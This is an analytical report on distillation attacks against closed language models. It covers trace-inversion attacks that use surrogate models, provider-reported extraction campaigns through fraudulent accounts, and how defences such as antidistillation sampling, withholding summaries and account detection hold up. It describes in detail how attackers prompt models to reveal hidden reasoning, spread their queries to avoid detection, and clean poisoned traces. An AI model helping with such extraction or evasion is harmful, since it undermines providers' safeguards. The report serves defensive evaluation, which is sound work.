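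Nearly all the computing behind such a student goes into training the base model, which the attacker can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its open model Kimi K2.5. That is around 640 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter student would need for fine-tuning.

A weak surrogate saves the attacker very little money. Generating 10,000 traces with a strong open model would cost a few hundred dollars, and R1's traces for the OpenThoughts questions are already public. Cost would therefore be a reason to use a surrogate like R1-Weak only if the attacker had almost no money. A better reason would be that no open model was good at the attacker's task.

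### How far the free alternative lags behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

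By this measure, GPT-5.4 mini, the commercial victim in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, had no lead over Kimi K2.5 or K2.6. GPT-5.4 mini scores 148.7 on the index. Kimi K2.5, released seven weeks before it, scores 148.2, and Kimi K2.6, released five weeks after it, scores 151.6. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each score. R1's updated version of May 2025 scores only 142.2, although R1 did about as well as GPT-5.4 mini on the three tests in those experiments. An attacker in spring 2026 could therefore have had a stronger surrogate than either of the two that Zhang and colleagues tried.

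An attacker with ordinary resources never has to use a surrogate much weaker than the closed models of six months ago. Someone without the hardware to run a large open model can pay a company that hosts it. The experiments with R1-Weak help show how the attack works, but few attackers would choose a surrogate that weak.

The lag also limits how much an attacker can gain from a victim. A student that matched a leading closed model would be about four to six months ahead of the best open model, and the attacker could get a similar model for free by waiting that long. With R1-Weak as the surrogate, no Qwen student closed more than 14% of the gap to its victim on any test. Larger students would probably do better. But if the attack closes only a small part of the gap, the student has to start out close to the best open model, or it will end up worse than a model the attacker could have downloaded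 for free.

Other measurements suggest that a victim can be more than four months ahead of open models. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. This is probably because developers of open models train more closely to the public tests, which Epoch AI also gives as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills, including six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

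A lag in months is also a poor measure of the remaining gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that article's index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Waiting for a better open model doesn't work for a laboratory that builds the best one, so that laboratory has the most to gain from attacking a closed model. It also has the least use for a weak surrogate, because it can generate traces with its own model. If such laboratories distil closed models, as American companies allege, then some of the open models' capability comes from distillation, and they would lag further behind closed models without it.

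### The campaigns that providers report

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It has since reported much larger numbers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a figure of more than 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, through over 3,500 accounts. Exame adds more than 12 million that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Pricing them all at 1.7 cents puts them on the same scale as the laboratory experiment:

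| Alleged operator | Period or date of report | Exchanges with Claude | Cost at 1.7 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | $2,600 |
| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | $59,000 |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 13 million | $225,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12 million | $208,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | $2.6 million |

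These figures are not estimates of what anyone paid. At Fable's price, 151 million queries of the same length would cost about $29 million, but only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved its most expensive classes of model. It is also unclear whether an exchange is a single request or a whole conversation. According to Anthropic's February post, all three companies sought agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, so many exchanges may have been single steps in long sessions.

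Adding up the totals from different announcements risks counting some exchanges twice. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one for the 151 million.

Other providers have made similar reports. In February, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek's attempts to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. At 1.7 cents each, those prompts would cost about $1,700, which a university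 group could afford. In September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked its core to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

Much smaller projects are common in published research. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They used half as many answers as Zhang and colleagues did in their main experiment, though their student model was ten times larger.

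### What the campaigns collected

No public source shows that any of these campaigns used an inverter trained on a surrogate. In the cases that providers describe, the operators mostly tried to get the reasoning from the victim itself. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response. The accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba shared a fixed prompt for extracting Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which doesn't require reconstructing any reasoning.

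Two descriptions come closer to trace inversion. Anthropic said in its February post that Moonshot tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's reasoning traces, but didn't say how. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some attackers had frontier models speculate about the reasoning behind other models' responses. That reconstruction would come from a strong model, so it doesn't support the idea that a weak one is enough.

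Attackers have little need for an inverter while they can get the reasoning more directly. Better safeguards could change that, but so far attackers have reportedly responded by switching to another company's model. IBTimes UK cites anonymous sources who say that tighter protection at Anthropic pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not confirmed this, and nobody has published technical records that would verify it.

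Attackers don't collect all their data through accounts they control. According to Tom's Hardware, developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and trained on its responses. The price per query is a poor estimate of what the attacker spends on such data, because paying customers cover part of the cost.

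### The dispute over the campaigns

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI. According to The Straits Times, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

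Critics also point to the accusers' own conduct. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. This weakens the companies' moral complaint, though it doesn't make their accusations less likely to be true.

The providers have an interest in how governments and the public see the threat. Anthropic supports controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and its February post presents the campaigns as another reason for them. If Chinese models improved because of copying, their progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records. SCSP, whose report is about protecting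 the American lead, describes the counts as provider allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

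The timing doesn't settle the matter either. In a chart that SCSP bases on Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinks from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grows to about 9 by November 2025. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported took place in 2026, after most of that narrowing. But American agencies date the practice to 2024, so earlier distillation may have helped narrow the gap, and the gap might have grown faster without it. SCSP concludes that benchmark data alone can't separate the effect of distillation from engineering gains. Only the accused companies could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the victim's outputs.

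## Which defences matter when the attacker works from answers

Most published defences against distillation protect the reasoning trace by hiding it or altering it so that student models learn little from it. An attacker who uses trace inversion never reads the victim's trace, so these defences work only if they also change something the attacker does read.

| What the defence changes | Examples | Effect on an inverter that reads only answers and summaries |
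|---|---|---|
| The hidden trace | encrypting it, poisoning it | none, unless the damage spreads to the summary or answer |
| The summary | shortening it, withholding it | weakens the attack, probably most when the surrogate is weak |
| The answer | refusing, leaving out steps | weakens the attack, but customers lose the same information |
| The account | query limits, detection, bans | limits how many answers the attacker can collect |

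### Poisoning the trace

A provider that alters its traces also needs a surrogate, because it doesn't know which student the attacker will train. It has to tune the defence on a stand-in, which *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) calls the proxy student. The paper's method changes how the victim picks each token, so that a student trained on the resulting text gets worse at a task the provider wants to protect.

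The provider first measures the proxy's loss on that task, then makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a small step ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For every token *x* that could come next, it compares the two copies:

Δ(*x*) = [ log *p*<sub>worse</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>proxy</sub>(*x*) ] ÷ ε

If Δ is positive, making the proxy worse at the task also makes it more likely to write *x*. The reverse is approximately true as well, so training the proxy on *x* makes it worse at the task. (Both effects depend on the inner product of the same two gradients.) The victim then picks each token with a probability proportional to

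exp( log *p*<sub>victim</sub>(*x*) ÷ τ + λΔ(*x*) )

where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 1 and the victim would normally write "so" 60% of the time and "but" 40%. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "but", the weight of "but" rises from 0.4 to 1.09, and its probability rises to 64%.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the victim, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy, and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The victim could keep about 70% accuracy while training on its traces left the student scoring lower than before. When they made the traces equally harmful by raising the temperature alone, the victim's accuracy fell to about 20%.

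In one published example, the victim is asked for a painter's sales this month, which were twice last month's eight large paintings at $60 and four small ones at $30. At a setting that leaves the victim about 71% accurate, its trace opens with "XML-Rpc" and several repetitions of "fiber", then contains a refusal to help with sales calculations. The solution after the trace is clear and correct, adding $480 and $120 to get $600 and doubling that to $1,200. A student trained on this trace would learn nonsense, but an inverter that takes only the question and the solution would still have usable inputs.

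Zhang and colleagues conclude that trace inversion is immune to defences that disturb the internal reasoning, as long as the answers and summaries are correct. That condition may not always hold, because a poisoned victim gets more answers wrong and a summary of a nonsensical trace might be nonsensical too. Their conclusion is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test the attack on a poisoned victim.

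### How well one proxy stands in for other students

The Llama student came from a different model family than the Qwen proxy, so the defence doesn't depend on the defender guessing the attacker's exact model. But this was only one pairing, and the student was about the same size as the proxy.

Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, kept the same victim and student but replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. At the strength λ they had chosen for the larger proxy, the victim's accuracy fell to 21.4%. Roughly halving λ brought it back to 81.6%. A provider could catch this problem before release by testing its own model, but it can't test every student an attacker might train. These experiments used students with at most 3 billion parameters.

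The attacker's effort also matters. At the corrected strength, a student that gave more weight to the most useful traces scored 11.9 points higher than one that weighted them all equally. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested the original defence against attackers with different resources. Simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy, and at the milder settings a larger query budget recovered nearly all of it. They argue that tests should allow the attacker at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs. If a defence makes answers worse, customers will ask again, and an attacker can do the same.

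### What remained after reinforcement learning

In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on students that were then trained with reinforcement learning. They used the same Qwen2.5-3B proxy and three strengths of poisoning, which reduced the victim's performance on the training questions by 10%, 30% and 86%. The table gives each student's average over GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500.

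| Traces the student trained on | Qwen2.5-0.5B: before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B: after RL | Llama-3.2-3B: before RL | Llama-3.2-3B: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unpoisoned | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Poisoned, victim loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Poisoned, victim loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Poisoned, victim loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

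Before reinforcement learning, the defence's 30% setting removed about half of the Qwen student's gain from distillation and 70% of the Llama student's. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen students at the two lower settings had caught up with the unpoisoned one, so Javaheri and colleagues describe the defence as broken.

This result is weaker than it looks. Even unpoisoned traces raised the Qwen student's final average by only 0.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, so there was almost no gain for poisoning to remove. Minerva is a better test because unpoisoned traces added 2.5 points there, and students at the two lower settings kept nearly all of that gain.

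The Llama results suggest the opposite. Unpoisoned traces raised the final average by 3.6 points, but students trained on poisoned traces finished 2.0 and 2.9 points below the student that had only practised. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the poisoned victim may simply have been a worse teacher.

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reliably undo poisoning. A more convincing objection is that poisoning harms customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service, and weaker settings had no noticeable effect on the Llama student's score after distillation.

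### Newer ways to alter traces

Customers can lose more than accuracy. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that antidistillation sampling could produce broken fragments and switch languages in the middle of a trace, even when the final answer was right. The method also slows the service, because the proxy has to run alongside the victim for every token.

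Dao and colleagues' alternative uses the proxy only in advance, to train a small add-on that adjusts the victim's token scores in a direction that should hinder a student. The training penalises moving too far from the victim's normal output. The provider can then turn the adjustment up or down without retraining. Dao and colleagues report much weaker students and a victim that performs nearly as well as before. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) instead changes only a few influential parts of each trace, so the traces stay coherent and the changes are harder to detect.

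In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrite the finished reasoning trace. This reduced a student model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to 10%, which is close to random guessing. Methods like this could be valuable to a provider that wants to show its traces, but they do nothing against an attacker who discards the traces and reconstructs the reasoning from the answers.

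### Shortening or withholding summaries

Withholding summaries weakens trace inversion. Without them, the weak-surrogate attack on R1 left the Qwen student below its original score on two of three tests. The effect was smaller with a strong surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-5.4 mini with R1 as the surrogate, removing the summaries lowered the Qwen student's scores by only 1.2 to 4.2 points. Withholding summaries therefore seems to work best against attackers with weak surrogates, who pose the least threat.

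A provider could easily underestimate how much its summaries help an attacker if it tests only direct training on them. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, it scored 19.8% on MATH500, 1.6% on JEEBench and zero on LiveCodeBench. But the same kind of summaries improved the student models when an inverter expanded them first.

Shorter summaries might be a compromise, but there is little evidence for them. In Javaheri and colleagues' attack, Claude's short summaries worked about as well as its real traces, but those traces were also short, so the summaries left little out. A useful experiment would shorten one victim's summaries in stages and keep everything else the same. Shortening also can't help much when the answer already contains the working, as it did in the vector exercise.

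If the provider removed reasoning summaries, customers would lose their only view of how the model reached its answer. Customers can use a summary to spot when the model misread the question or made an assumption they would reject. Javaheri and colleagues also cite reports that showing summaries instead of full traces keeps passwords and access keys from leaking.

### Changing or refusing the answer

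Customers pay for the answer, so providers have little room to degrade it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. An attacker who wants to train a model on proofs can send the same request, and leaving out steps would hurt both. It may hurt the attacker less, because an inverter can fill in some of the gaps, while the researcher needs correct steps.

Refusing a whole subject is more practical. An inverter can't reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer the attacker never receives. Anthropic blocks Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that the block stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own cyber skills. But people who defend computer systems also lose access to those answers, so refusing a whole subject makes sense only in fields where the answers themselves are dangerous.

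Watermarks are statistical patterns that a provider hides in its text so that copying can be identified afterwards. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a watermark would survive inversion and training. It would at least be diluted, because the attacker's own inverter writes the long trace in each training example and only the short answer comes from the victim.

### Limiting and detecting accounts

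Limits on accounts can affect every version of the attack, because each one needs the victim's answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with R1 as the surrogate, a limit that halved the attacker's 10,000 queries would have removed the Qwen student's gain on MATH500 but only part of its gain on JEEBench.

It is hard to tell which accounts to limit. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* explains that a single request in a distillation campaign often looks harmless, and that the pattern appears when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Trace inversion would be harder to recognise, because its requests are ordinary questions that don't ask for the model's reasoning. It would also involve fewer accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account,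 and at that rate Zhang and colleagues' main experiment would have needed only 15 accounts.

Providers could look for questions from public training datasets, since Zhang and colleagues took all their questions from OpenThoughts. But this could also flag researchers who test models with public questions, and an attacker could avoid it by writing new ones.

Detection can also come too late. Javaheri and colleagues believe that current systems mostly identify campaigns in hindsight. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign was still the largest of the three Anthropic reported in February. Within 24 hours of a new Claude release, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

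Faster detection across many accounts would help stop trace inversion. It could also catch attackers who use a closed model to grade their own model's answers, which no change to the traces or summaries can prevent.

### What providers did in September and October 2026

Attackers have sometimes extracted hidden reasoning traces directly from closed models, and much of the providers' recent work aims to stop this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes stricter checks on how developers can reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning later in a conversation. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the checks apply to every API account. For several other models, they apply only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On some models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

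Honest developers' software may now fail if it condenses old messages or changes the available tools partway through a conversation. The developers can adapt the software or choose to have the affected reasoning dropped, but without that reasoning Claude may use many more tokens.

On October 12, Anthropic said that its new measures had reduced the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That figure rests on the claim that attackers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This may be a success against direct extraction, but it doesn't measure attacks that need no reasoning tokens.

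Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker extracts 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning in each of a million exchanges, then switches to trace inversion and collects a million answers and summaries. Anthropic's measure would fall from 2 billion tokens to zero, unless the company counts summaries as reasoning. The attacker would still have enough material to repeat Zhang and colleagues' main experiment 100 times. The measure also depends on Anthropic recognising which accounts belong to attackers.

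OpenAI's September announcement of a disrupted campaign, reported by IBTimes UK, has a similar limitation. The network involved more than 15,000 users, but that figure doesn't show how many answers the attackers had already collected or whether those answers could improve a student. To find out whether they could, a provider would have to train students itself.

### A test that a provider could run

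A provider is better placed than outside researchers to test its defences against trace inversion, because it has the victim model's real traces and can change what the model shows. It could attack its own model with the same questions three times, with the model showing full summaries, short summaries and no summaries.

The surrogates should range from a model as weak as R1-Weak to the best open model available, and at least some should have no connection to the victim. For each surrogate and type of output, the provider would train an inverter and then students from two model families. It would also need these comparisons:

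- the untouched student;
- students trained on each surrogate's own correct traces;
- a student trained on public traces, such as R1's in OpenThoughts;
- a student trained on traces that the inverter writes from public reference answers, which shows whether the victim's answers matter;
- a student trained on the victim's real traces.

Every student, including the untouched one, would then get the same reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues list one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report among the evaluations that stopped before reinforcement learning. Each run should be repeated at least three times, and the provider should state how many queries it allowed the attacker, as Libon and colleagues recommend.

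The result to report is how much the victim's output helped:

advantage from the victim = best score with the victim's output − best score without it

Zhang and colleagues' May results allow a rough version of this calculation for Qwen before reinforcement learning. Of the students trained without the victim, the one trained on R1's public traces did best.

| Surrogate, and what GPT-5.4 mini showed | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
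|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Weak, answers and summaries | +1.0 | −12.1 | −7.6 |
| R1, answers and summaries | +3.8 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| R1, answers only | −0.4 | −2.1 | −5.5 |

In these single runs, the victim's output gave the attacker a clear advantage only on MATH500 with the strong surrogate, and withholding summaries removed that advantage. A provider with these results would have little reason to withhold summaries from all its customers. That could change if the victim were far ahead of every open model.

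The main part of the test would require training 72 students, to cover four surrogates, three types of output, two student models and three repetitions. This would cost about $3,000 at the earlier estimate of $42 per student, plus about $500 for 12 inverters. Reinforcement learning would cost more, but a provider could first measure pass@64 and continue with only the most informative students. The provider would have to repeat the test as open models improve, because each new one gives attackers a stronger surrogate and better free traces.
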